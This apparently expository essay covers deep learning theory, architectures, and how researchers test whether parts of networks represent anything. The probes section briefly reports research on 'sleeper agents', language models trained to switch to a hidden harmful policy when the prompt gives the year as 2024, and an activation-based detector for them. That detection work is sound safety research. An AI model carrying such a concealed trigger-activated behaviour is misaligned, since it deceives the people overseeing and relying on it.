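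- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. If one removes the function f from every unit, the network can compute only weighted sums, but its training is still complicated enough to be interesting. With two such units in a row, equal small starting weights and a target slope s, the product u of the weights follows du/dt = 2u(s − u). It grows at first at a rate of about 2s, so the network learns strong patterns before weak ones. This may help it to pick up the signal before the noise.
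- Networks become easier to analyse as their width goes to infinity. Depending on how one scales the weights, such a network is either "lazy", with hidden activations that hardly change during training, or "rich", with hidden layers that adapt to the data.
- Simple empirical laws describe some overall quantities. Test loss falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of weights and the computing power. If the exponent for data were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would cut the loss by about a fifth.
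- Researchers can work out how settings such as the learning rate should change with a network's size. Engineers can then tune a small network and carry the settings over to a large one.
- Similar behaviour appears in very different systems. Image generators with different architectures, for instance, can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The first and third strands bear most directly on generalisation. Theorists can predict the test error quite accurately for networks that stay close to their starting weights. But these "lazy" networks don't learn new features, and the theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs. The scaling laws hold for large, realistic models, but Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law, or can reliably predict the exponents. They also list as an open question whether deep learning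 minimises any precise kind of complexity, and if so whether it is description length, the size of the weights or something else. Wilson's answer relies on description length, so its central idea is still unsettled for them.

They answer sceptics who complain that decades of work have produced no theory by saying that large networks are recent, that there is much more to measure now, and that more people are working on the problem. Those are reasons for hope more than evidence. They have a better reply to the objection that solvable models are too primitive for us to learn about large language models from them. The rules for carrying over learning rates came from theory and already work on large models.

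Other theorists are more cautious. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism, and treats deep learning theory as a family of partly overlapping programmes, each with its own assumptions. Mainali (2026), in *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network*, studies the kind of model Simon and colleagues have in mind, and says there is still no general theory of which features a nonlinear network learns.

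### What a good bound leaves open

Even a complete theory of generalisation might not help the radiologist. Batterman and Woodward point out that the features of data that explain a network's success may be too complex to translate into anything people recognise. They also point out that explaining why networks generalise differs from explaining why a network made a particular classification. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own.

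The compression bound depends on the training error, the number of examples, the number of bits and the chosen δ. Suppose that one network detects fluid in the lung and another detects the technician's letter, which happens to appear on most of the pneumonia scans. If both have the same training error and compress to the same size, they get the same guarantee. The guarantee holds for both as long as new scans come from the same source and the letter keeps appearing on them, so we can't tell from the bound whether unit 47 responds to fluid or to ink. A 5% limit on the error rate also applies to new scans on average, so it doesn't explain what in the man's own scan produced his score of 0.91.

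## Why one architecture succeeds where another fails

Buckner asked why deep convolutional networks succeed where other architectures do poorly. One network can perform worse than another because it cannot compute the right function at any practical size, or because it can compute that function but needs far more examples to learn it. Depth helps mainly with the first problem, by letting a small network compute complicated functions, while convolution helps mainly with the second, by reducing the number of examples needed to learn a good function.

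### Depth

The product (a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂) … (a₂₀ + b₂₀) needs 20 additions and 19 multiplications. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every way of picking a or b from each bracket, which makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, terms. The factorised form is so much shorter because it works in stages and reuses each result in the next stage.

In 2011 Delalleau and Bengio, in *Shallow vs. Deep Sum-Product Networks*, proved that the same thing can happen in networks whose units either multiply their inputs or take a weighted sum. Their deep networks alternate the two operations, so a network with four inputs can compute x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and one with 16 inputs applies the same pattern again to four such results. For n inputs the deep network needs n − 1 units, while a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2^(√n − 1). The difference is small for 64 inputs, where the minimums are 63 and 128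 units, but for 1,024 inputs they are 1,023 and about two billion.

Few people use networks of that kind, but Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar advantage for rectifiers. A rectifier network with one input computes a function whose graph consists of straight pieces, and the number of pieces measures how complicated the function can be. Each layer can fold its input, so that different inputs give the same activation and the later layers treat them alike. Two rectifiers are enough for a simple fold:

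g(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, g rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so 0.2 and 0.8 both give 0.4. If the next layer applies g again, the graph has four straight pieces, and a third layer makes eight. Ten layers use 20 rectifiers and produce 1,024 pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 rectifiers produces at most 21.

These results are about the best possible choice of weights. Delalleau and Bengio say that they do not deal with learning, and that training may never find the efficient deep solution even if one exists. Montúfar and colleagues point out that small changes to the weights leave the pieces intact, so the complicated functions do not depend on exact weights, but they may still be very rare among all the functions a network could compute. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) also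 reports that a deep rectifier network can have more pieces than every shallow network with the same number of units only if it has more units than inputs. For the hospital's 150-by-150-pixel scans, that means more than 22,500 units.

So depth can determine whether a network is feasible, provided the task requires a function that benefits from depth. Nobody has proved that recognising pneumonia requires such a function. Depth also can't explain why a convolutional network beats a fully connected one, since a fully connected network can be just as deep.

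### Convolution and the number of examples

Suppose a layer takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, and produces 64 maps of the same size. With 3-by-3 filters, it has 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 weights, excluding biases. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs has 150,528 × 3,211,264 weights, or about 480 billion. If each output takes input only from its own 3-by-3 window, the number falls to about 87 million. If every window also uses the same weights, it falls to 1,728.

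Very large networks often generalise well, so having fewer weights can't be the whole explanation for better generalisation. A wide enough fully connected network can also do everything a convolutional one does, because training could in principle set the unnecessary weights to zero and make the others equal wherever the convolutional network shares them. Any explanation therefore has to show that training won't do this without a great many examples.

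Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved this for some simple tasks. Their proof relies on a symmetry. Suppose we replace each pixel value in every scan, old and new, with a fixed mixture of all the pixel values in that scan. (This rotates the 22,500-dimensional space of scans, not the pictures themselves.) The mixed scans would look like noise to a radiologist. But if a fully connected network's random starting weights favour no direction and it learns by ordinary gradient descent, it would do just as well on them as on the originals, because each unit in its first layer already takes a weighted sum of all the pixels. The network therefore gains nothing from neighbouring pixels belonging together.

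Their simplest example has images of d pixels that are all zero except for one, which is +1 or −1. The label is the sign of that pixel. Because of the symmetry, a fully connected network's prediction for a new image can depend only on the image's overlaps with the training images. If there are fewer than d/2 training images, then at least half the time the new image's non-zero pixel is in a position where no training image had one. All the overlaps are then zero and the network can only guess, so it gets at least a quarter of all new images wrong. For images the size of the hospital's scans, this holds for any training set of fewer than 11,250 images. A filter with a single weight, applied at every pixel, can learn the task from one image.

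In Li and colleagues' main result, the input is a list of 2d random numbers, and the label records whether the first or second half has the larger sum of squares. To reach a fixed accuracy, a fully connected network needs a number of examples that grows as d², however deep or wide it is, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that does not depend on d. The proof again uses the symmetry. A learner that cannot distinguish a task from its rotated versions has to be able to learn all of them. Identifying the right one among so many takes on the order of d² bits, and each label supplies at most one. Li and colleagues also tried a similar task on small colour images, where the label depended on which of two colour channels was stronger. Convolutional networks with ten channels in each hidden layer consistently beat fully connected ones with thousands of units per layer, both on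 random noise and on photographs from CIFAR-10.

The d² result does not cover Adam, a popular training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Shuffling the pixels the same way in every image still makes no difference to how well a fully connected network learns with Adam, and this is enough to prove a weaker result. Suppose the task is to tell whether the two white pixels in a row of d pixels are side by side or have one pixel between them. A network unaffected by shuffling needs at least d/10 examples to reach an expected error of 25%, or 2,250 examples if d is 22,500. A convolutional learner that always finds the best fit needs seven examples to get the task completely right with 95% probability.

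These proofs make "better inductive bias" precise, but their tasks favor convolution because the same operation is useful at every position, as convolution assumes. Experiments have to show whether X-rays are similar enough to these tasks. Saraiva and colleagues trained both kinds of network on children's X-rays, and the convolutional one did only about two percentage points better than the fully connected one.

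### Transformational abstraction

Buckner's explanation starts with why everyday categories are hard to recognise. A chair seen from the front has little in common, pixel for pixel, with the same chair seen from above. Computer vision researchers call size, position and rotation nuisance variables, which change the image a great deal without changing what it shows. A cat and a dog photographed head-on may look more alike than the front and back of the same cat, but a good classifier has to group the two views of the cat together.

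An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, where cat images occupy one region and dog images another. Buckner, borrowing a comparison from neuroscientists, says that nuisance variation tangles these regions together like sheets of paper crumpled into a ball. Each round of filtering and pooling uncrumples them a little, until a simple boundary can separate cats from dogs. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction. He defines one format as more abstract than another, relative to a set of classification tasks, if it better tolerates the nuisance variation in those tasks.

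The mechanism depends on filters, pooling and depth together. Suppose each side of a triangle can lie in any of four nearby positions. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 versions of the triangle. If pooling first merges the four positions of each side, a unit in the next layer has to recognise only one combination. The same reduction happens again in later layers.

The idea is much older than its success. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to it anywhere in a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built both kinds of response into a network called Neocognitron in 1979, and it outperformed other networks of the time at reading handwritten digits. But for decades nobody could reliably train such deep networks by backpropagation, until rectifiers and faster hardware helped solve the problem. The architecture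 also needed a training method that worked for it, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found from the opposite direction.

Buckner's AlphaGo example is weaker evidence for his account than it looks. AlphaGo is the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. With its search procedure switched off, its convolutional networks still won 85% of their games against Pachi, a strong Go program that simulated more than 100,000 games per turn. This result fits Buckner's account, because patterns on a Go board keep much of their significance when they are rotated or moved. But the games were between a network and a search program, so they don't show whether a fully connected network with the same training would have done worse.

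Buckner first presents pooling as the step that leaves out irrelevant detail, but he then reports a 2016 finding by Hong and others that information about nuisance variables, such as pose and position, is most accessible in the deepest layers. If so, the network doesn't simply discard this information, and "uncrumpling" is a better description than "leaving out". Researchers also disagree about whether max-pooling is necessary, and Buckner allows that other ways of shrinking the maps might work.

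### What images are like

Convolution and pooling can help only if images have the right structure. Batterman and Woodward describe that structure using photographs that Ruderman and Bialek took in a New Jersey state park in the 1990s, mostly of trees, rocks and a stream. Ruderman and Bialek averaged the contrast over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, then 4 by 4, and so on up to 32 by 32, which is much like zooming out. After rescaling, the distribution of contrast had the same shape at every block size. The variation in the images at spatial frequency k, meaning how finely light and dark alternate, was proportional to 1/k^(2 − η), with η about 0.19. Each doubling of the frequency divides the variation by about 3.5, whether the starting point is coarse shapes or fine texture. Even when Ruderman turned every pixel black or white, η rose only to 0.20.

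This scale invariance arises because brightness changes little within an object and jumps at its edge, and because objects differ in size and distance and so appear in all sizes. Correlations between pairs of pixels are enough to suggest where one object ends and the next begins, but Batterman and Woodward argue that telling a dog from a cat requires correlations among three or more pixels.

Two classes of images can differ even when their pairwise correlations are the same. In a toy example, each image has three pixels, each either +1 or −1. The product of the pixels is always +1 in one class and always −1 in the other, and all the allowed combinations are equally common. Within either class, every pixel averages zero and every pair is uncorrelated, so the class can be identified only from all three pixels together. Batterman and Woodward cite work by Refinetti and others as evidence that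 networks do learn such higher-order correlations. In that work, networks were trained on artificial copies of CIFAR-10 that matched its means and covariances but kept different amounts of its higher-order structure. The results suggest that networks learn the simpler statistics first and the higher-order ones later.

A referee objected that none of this shows that the data matter in their own right. If a network prefers smooth functions, and smooth functions suit images, we could equally say that the network has a restricted class of functions available to it. Batterman and Woodward agree that this redescription is sometimes possible, but reply that it changes nothing. The same network, with the same restrictions, can fit both real and random labels, but it generalises only from the real ones. They also point to tables of data, where neighbouring columns might be a patient's age and blood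 pressure. Tables lack the smoothness and local correlations of images, and deep networks do less well on them than methods based on decision trees. Also, few photographs are hard to classify as cat or dog, and that could change without any change in the functions a network can learn.

The reply does explain why a given network does well on photographs rather than on random labels or tables, but Buckner's contrast is different. When two architectures learn from the same scans, the data alone cannot explain why one does better. Much of the evidence that Batterman and Woodward use also applies to both architectures. Gradient descent favours small weights in either, and one study they rely on found image-like statistics in the trained weights of fully connected layers.

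Their account does explain the difference between architectures when combined with the symmetry that Li and colleagues used. Local correlations suit small filters, and scale invariance suggests that filtering will work again after pooling shrinks the map. Mixing all the pixels together would destroy the local correlations, yet a fully connected network would learn just as well from the mixed images, so it has no built-in way to use those correlations.

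### Predicting the pictures a network makes

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, give the most detailed test of how much locality and shared weights explain. A diffusion model generates images. Engineers add noise to training images until only noise is left, and train a network to estimate how to change a noisy image to remove the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and follows the network's estimates step by step.

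For any finite set of training images there is an ideal estimate. Apart from factors that depend on the noise level, it moves the current image x by

Σᵢ W(i | x) · (xᵢ − x)

where xᵢ is a training image and W(i | x) is the probability that x is a noisy version of it. The closer x comes to one training image, the larger the share of that image becomes, and the more strongly it pulls. The process ends in an exact copy. So a network that learned its task perfectly could only reproduce its training images, and yet diffusion models make pictures that nobody has seen before.

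Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to two constraints on convolutional networks. The network's estimate for a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of that pixel (locality), and if the whole image shifts, the estimates shift with it (equivariance). They worked out the best possible estimate under each constraint. Equivariance alone yields only shifted copies of the training images. With locality alone, different patches can come from different training images, but each must keep its original position. With both constraints, a patch can come from any position in any training image. The result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally, and the number of possible mosaics is enormous.

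Kamb and Ganguli then compared the pictures these formulas predict with those that trained networks produced from the same noise. The formulas involve no training, and the two researchers adjusted only the size of the neighbourhood at each stage. On four collections of small images (digits, clothes, faces and CIFAR-10), the median r² between the predicted and actual pictures (1 is a perfect match) was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-predicted architecture on each. The theory also reproduces a familiar mistake, pictures with the wrong number of limbs. This happens because the neighbourhoods are small late in the process, so distant parts of a body cannot affect one another.

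*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the account to models in which each pixel takes one of K discrete values, which makes the effect of locality easy to count. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, but only 512 possible 3-by-3 patches. Even a modest training set can therefore contain nearly every patch that matters, although no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible images. The explanation should weaken when the dataset is small and the patches are large or their pixels can take many values.

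Few other accounts of a network's success predict its individual outputs. But "success" here means making sensible new pictures, which is different from labelling scans correctly. The formulas also need the whole training set. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) looks for a simpler theory that would summarise the data in a few numbers. When the network includes attention, which connects distant parts of the image, the median r² on CIFAR-10 falls to about 0.77. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention turns the local mosaics into coherent objects.

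### Networks with less built in

The vision transformer is the best-known test of whether networks need convolution to do well on images. Its tokens are square patches of an image, and attention can link any two of them from the first layer on. It still applies the same weights to every patch, but little else in it is designed for images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) found that it was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks after training on about 1.3 million photographs, but matched or beat them after training on 300 million.

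Multilayer perceptrons, which consist of fully connected layers, have even fewer assumptions built in. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with them, roughly what an ordinary convolutional network can achieve. But the perceptrons first had to train on millions of other photographs, whereas a convolutional network can reach that accuracy with only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose proof assumes random starting weights, because the earlier training gave the perceptrons starting weights that already reflected which pixels tend to go together.

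Comparisons between architectures can also mislead if the training differs. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) raised a standard convolutional network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 78.8% just by using more modern training methods. Many gaps that people credit to architecture are about that size. Simon and colleagues report that convolutional networks and transformers perform similarly on images when trained with the same computing power, amount of data and methods.

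With enough data, then, a network can learn much of what convolution builds in. This limits Buckner's explanation without refuting it. Filtering and pooling are not necessary for success on images, but they may still be why convolutional networks did so well with the datasets of the 2010s. A transformer also has to cope with changes in position and size, but it may learn to do so from examples. The design still matters a good deal for a hospital that trains a network from scratch on several thousand scans.

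### Recall and copying in language models

Some differences between architectures persist even with more data. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time, updating a fixed-size summary called its state. State-space models, a newer family, work similarly. A transformer instead keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons a transformer makes between tokens, but only doubles the computation a recurrent network does.

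The fixed state limits how much the network can copy. A random sequence of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains about 15,600 bits of information. If the state holds fewer bits than that, at least two different sequences must lead to the same state, and the network will produce the same copy for both, however it was trained. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) made this argument precise and proved that a two-layer transformer can copy sequences whose length is exponential in its size. They also found that pretrained transformers were far better than pretrained state-space models at copying text and retrieving information from it. Ordinary prose is more predictable than random tokens, so a fixed state can store longer passages of it than the proof might suggest.

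Language models without attention still do worse on ordinary text. In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 language models, some with attention and some that combined convolutions with gating (multiplication by values that depend on the input). The best models without attention were up to 2.1 points worse in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. Recall, the ability to reuse information from earlier in the text, accounted for 82% of the gap. For example, if a text has said that a Dr Okafor works in Leeds, a model should be able to complete "Dr Okafor, who works in" later on. On this kind of recall, a model with attention and 70 million weights beat one without attention that had 1.4 billion.

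If recall is the main weakness, adding a little attention should fix most of it. Arora and colleagues added a sparse form of attention to their convolutional models and closed 97.4% of the gap. Developers have since built larger hybrids. *Kimi Linear* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses three layers with a fixed-size state for every layer of full attention. Under the same training conditions, it did better than a model with full attention in every layer, and its store of keys and values was up to 75% smaller. Transformers' advantage in recall therefore doesn't show that every layer needs attention.

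## What it takes for part of a network to mean something

A representation is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong. Unit 47 in the hospital's network activates strongly on scans with a whitish area low in the lung, but this correlation alone doesn't make it a representation of fluid. Smoke is also correlated with fire, but we wouldn't call smoke mistaken when it comes from a fog machine.

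Machine learning researchers often use the word "representation" more loosely, for any activation between input and output. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) recalls the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that if anything that plays a causal part in the processing counts as a representation, then every network has representations, and saying so explains nothing.

### Three conditions

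Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out conditions that researchers can test on language models. She divides a network at some layer. The part below turns an input into a list of activations, h, and the part above turns h into an output. The activations represent a property Z, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, if they meet three conditions:

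- Information: across the inputs of the task, h carries information about Z.
- Use: the part above uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: on some input, at least in principle, h could be wrong about Z.

Harding calls these building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition. They fit the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of representations as internal states that have an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation, and that interact in internal processes to help perform some task.

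Information has a standard measure, mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z, in bits, before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between them, the mutual information, is symmetric. Fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, so the measure can't be used to tell which stands for the other. Information is also easy to come by. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure (2020)* shows that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Likewise, the raw pixels of a scan carry at least as much information about fluid as anything the network computes from them.

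Some philosophers, such as Fred Dretske, use "information" in a stricter sense: a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if every representation had to carry information in this sense, none could be false. Mutual information avoids the problem because it describes a pattern across many cases, and a pattern can have exceptions.

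Yetman accepts the conditions about information and use, in a slightly different form, but not the one about misrepresentation. Harding includes it because representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that a driver with a perfectly accurate map of Toronto will still get lost if she holds it upside down, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that shows only the highways correctly. These examples show that errors in a representation are neither necessary nor sufficient for failure. But both maps are capable of being wrong about where a street is, so the examples don't show that something incapable of being wrong could be a map.

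### A network with two hidden units

A very small network shows how the conditions come apart. Its inputs are p, which is 1 if the lower lung looks pale and 0 if not, and t, which is 1 if the technician's letter is on the film and 0 if not. It has two hidden units and one output:

A = max(0, p)
B = max(0, t)
y = 1 × A + 0 × B

The network flags a scan for pneumonia if y is above 0.5. Suppose the hospital tries it on 100 scans, 50 of which show fluid in the lungs. Of these 50, 45 look pale, and so do 5 of the other 50. Half of the 100 scans have the letter.

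B's activation always reveals whether the letter is there, so B carries one bit of information about the letter, the most possible. A is a less reliable guide to fluid. When A is 1, the chance of fluid is 90%, and when A is 0, it is 10%. Either way, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so A carries about 0.53 bits of information about fluid.

B does much worse than A on the condition of use. If an engineer fixes A at its average of 0.5 on every scan, the network flags nothing and its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. Fixing B at any value changes no output because B's weight is zero, so the network doesn't use the information in B, even though that information can be decoded perfectly.

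A can also be wrong. On the 5 pale scans without fluid, A is 1 and the network raises a false alarm. Setting A to 0 on these scans removes the false alarms, and setting it to 1 on the 5 scans with fluid but no paleness makes the network detect the fluid it had missed. By contrast, if a smudge hid the letter and left B at 0, nothing later in the network would go wrong as a result. A therefore meets all three conditions for representing fluid, while B carries information about the letter without representing it.

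One might object that A represents paleness, not fluid, and is right about paleness on all 100 scans. The ten mistakes would then arise because paleness and fluid don't always occur together. Harding acknowledges that philosophers disagree about such cases, and that on some theories a system that works normally in unhelpful circumstances isn't misrepresenting anything. She ties a representation to a task, which favours fluid here because the task is to find pneumonia. If the hospital used the same weights to sort films by brightness, the case for paleness would be stronger. What A represents therefore depends partly on what the network is used for, which nobody can determine by inspecting the weights.

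### Why a label doesn't supply a meaning

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that naming the parts of a network would not be enough to make it understandable. His example is a simple causal diagram, which people often consider much more interpretable than a neural network. In the diagram, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Wentworth then replaces "season", "rain" and the other labels with random strings. The mathematics and the predictions stay the same, but a reader can no longer tell what the diagram is about. The same mathematics could equally describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep.

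The labels made the diagram readable, but they didn't connect its nodes to the world. Somebody still has to show that the node called "rain" goes up when it rains, and Wentworth thinks this is the same job as finding out what a unit in a neural network responds to. In the toy network, for example, an engineer could rename B "fluid", and B would still respond only to the letter.

Critics reply that the diagram with random strings is still easier to follow than a deep network. One can see that the first node affects the last only through the nodes between them, and trace any result back to its causes. The people who build such a diagram can also fix what a node stands for, for example by connecting "season" to a calendar. The critics are right that readable structure helps explain how an output came about, but it does so even if nobody knows what the nodes stand for. The connection to the calendar,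 rather than the word "season", helps give that node its meaning. Wentworth adds that even in handwritten programs, variables often stop matching their names, which is how many ordinary bugs arise.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W and b are the probe's own weights and g usually turns the result into probabilities. The weights of the network under study don't change. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property, so probes test the first of Harding's conditions.

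Directions in a network's activation space can be very good detectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues), a survey from November 2026, describes a test on "sleeper agents", language models deliberately trained to behave normally if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to follow a hidden harmful policy if it gives 2024. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and others built a detector from pairs of short texts in which a person asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the assistant answers yes or no. They subtracted the average activations for one answer from the average for the other to get a direction, then measured how far the activations on other prompts pointed that way. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the detector scored the triggered prompt higher more than 99% of the time, although they had built it without examples of the trigger or the harmful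 behaviour. But MacDiarmid and colleagues thought the activations for the two kinds of prompt were so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them. The result is therefore good evidence that the detector works on these models, but much weaker evidence that the direction means danger.

A probe may also detect a property that merely tends to accompany the one researchers are looking for. Yetman describes how Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes on the activations of LLaMA, a language model with 30 billion weights, to tell true statements from false ones. Such probes were right between 72.2% and 97.3% of the time on six sets of statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. A probe that tracked truth would have to reverse its answer when "not" is inserted, so these probes were probably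 tracking something else that went with truth in the original statements. Yetman responds that the activations still carried information about truth, if only indirectly. This is true, but it satisfies only the information condition, which is not enough for a lie detector.

A large enough probe can memorise almost anything, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that the activations encode the property being probed. As a control, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels, for instance a random part of speech for each word in the vocabulary. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe scores 97% on real parts of speech and 60% on random ones, it probably relies on something in the activations. If it scores 97% and 93%, it may just have memorised the words. The control doesn't show whether a probe for truth has instead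 learned something correlated with truth, or whether the network uses the information.

### Labelled units and sparse autoencoders

Researchers using a probe choose a property and look for it in the activations, whereas in unit labelling they start from a unit and look for a property. Network Dissection, introduced by David Bau and colleagues in 2017, uses images in which people have outlined objects, materials and other things, and compares the outlines with the regions where a unit is most active. If a unit is active on 200 pixels, the trees in the image cover 300, and 100 pixels belong to both, then the two regions together cover 400 pixels and the overlap is 100 out of 400, or 25%. The unit gets the label with the best overlap across many images, provided the overlap is high enough.

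A label of this kind is again evidence about what information a unit carries. Neuroscientists have long had the same trouble with cells and brain regions. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, gives the example of the fusiform face area, which researchers named for its strong response to faces. Others later found that it also responded to cars in car experts and to birds in birdwatchers. Nearly everyone is an expert on faces, so it might be an area for expertise. Some labelled units do matter to what a network does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite later work by Bau's group in which changing interpretable units altered the network's behaviour, but also findings that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance.

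Unit labelling also fails if a network doesn't keep one property per unit. Suppose a later step in the toy network replaces A and B with their sum, s = A + B, and their difference, d = A − B, and the output becomes y = ½s + ½d, which is the same as before on every scan. But s is 1 both for a pale scan without the letter and for a normal scan with it, so neither "pale" nor "letter" is a good label for s. The information about paleness is in a direction that combines s and d.

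Large networks seem to do this on a grand scale. Many researchers think that they fit more features into a layer than it has units, by giving each feature its own direction at nearly a right angle to the others. This is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the directions. From the activations h, it computes a much longer list of numbers, z, and then uses z to reconstruct h:

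z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)
ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Training minimises the average over many inputs of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the numbers in z, and it pushes most of those numbers to zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction, and researchers label it by looking at the texts for which the corresponding number in z is large.

Researchers confusingly call both the direction and the property it responds to a "feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the terms philosophers use, "vehicle" for the internal state and "content" for what it represents. A sparse autoencoder identifies candidate vehicles, but researchers still need evidence for what those vehicles represent.

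The best-known result comes from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. As Yetman reports, Adly Templeton and others (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on activations halfway through the model and found one feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for brain sciences. When they fixed the bridge feature at ten times its original value, the model produced text about the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, including a claim to be the bridge. When they set the brain-science feature to a high value, the model's answer to which science is most interesting changed from physics to neuroscience. These interventions provide evidence that the model uses these features, which the autoencoders alone couldn't provide.

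A more demanding test is to replace part of the network's computation with predictions from sparse features and see whether the network's output changes. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and others trained a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which uses sparse features to predict the outputs of a transformer's small fully connected networks. Barez and colleagues report that when these predictions replaced all the real outputs in an 18-layer transformer, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts, which means the features left out much of what the model computed.

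One known failure, feature absorption, follows from the loss. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", with directions of length 1 at right angles. If both have the value 1 on the word "short", the penalty is 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them, with the value √2, reconstructs the activations equally well with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to merge part of the general direction into the specific feature, and the "starts with S" feature stays at zero on "short". That feature can look right on most examples and still miss some words that start with S. Autoencoders that start from different random weights also often share fewer than half of their features, so it is unclear whether there is one correct set.

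### Interventions and causal abstraction

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In amnesic probing, they take the direction w that a linear probe has found and remove it:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The new activations have no component along w, so this probe can no longer detect the property. If the network now does worse, and in the way we would expect from losing that property, it probably used the information. Harding discusses a model that must continue "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, that is evidence that the model used it. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the answer may be worse, but it is still singular, so the change has probably disturbed something else.

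Researchers have come closest to testing all three conditions on Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and others trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. The model's moves were legal 99.99% of the time. When the researchers withheld a quarter of the possible games from training and tested the model on the full range, 99.98% of its moves were still legal, so it can't simply have memorised games. Neel Nanda and others then found that a linear probe could read from the activations whether each square was empty, "mine" or "yours". When they added a vector to the activations that flipped one disc from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The activations now misrepresented the actual game, and the predictions were wrong in the way one would expect from that error. Late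 in a game, however, the model often computed its move before it had computed the state of the board, probably because nearly every empty square is a legal move by then. It may therefore use a representation on some inputs and not on others.

In that experiment, the researchers introduced the error themselves. For errors that a network makes on its own, Harding proposes the reverse test. Suppose the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until probes indicate that the word is a noun, and checks that probes for other properties give nearly the same results as before. If the suspicion is right, BERT should now give the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical. Such a test can support a claim about misrepresentation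 more or less strongly but never settle it, because one set of activations usually encodes many properties and in practice nobody can check them all.

Causal abstraction extends these tests from single properties to whole algorithms. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S, the sum of the first two, and then adds the third. A researcher runs the network on 2 + 3 + 7, copies the activations that supposedly hold S, and pastes them into a run on 1 + 1 + 4. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 6 to 9, because S is now 5 and the third number is still 4. The researcher repeats this "interchange intervention" on many pairs of inputs and counts how often the network gives the predicted answer.

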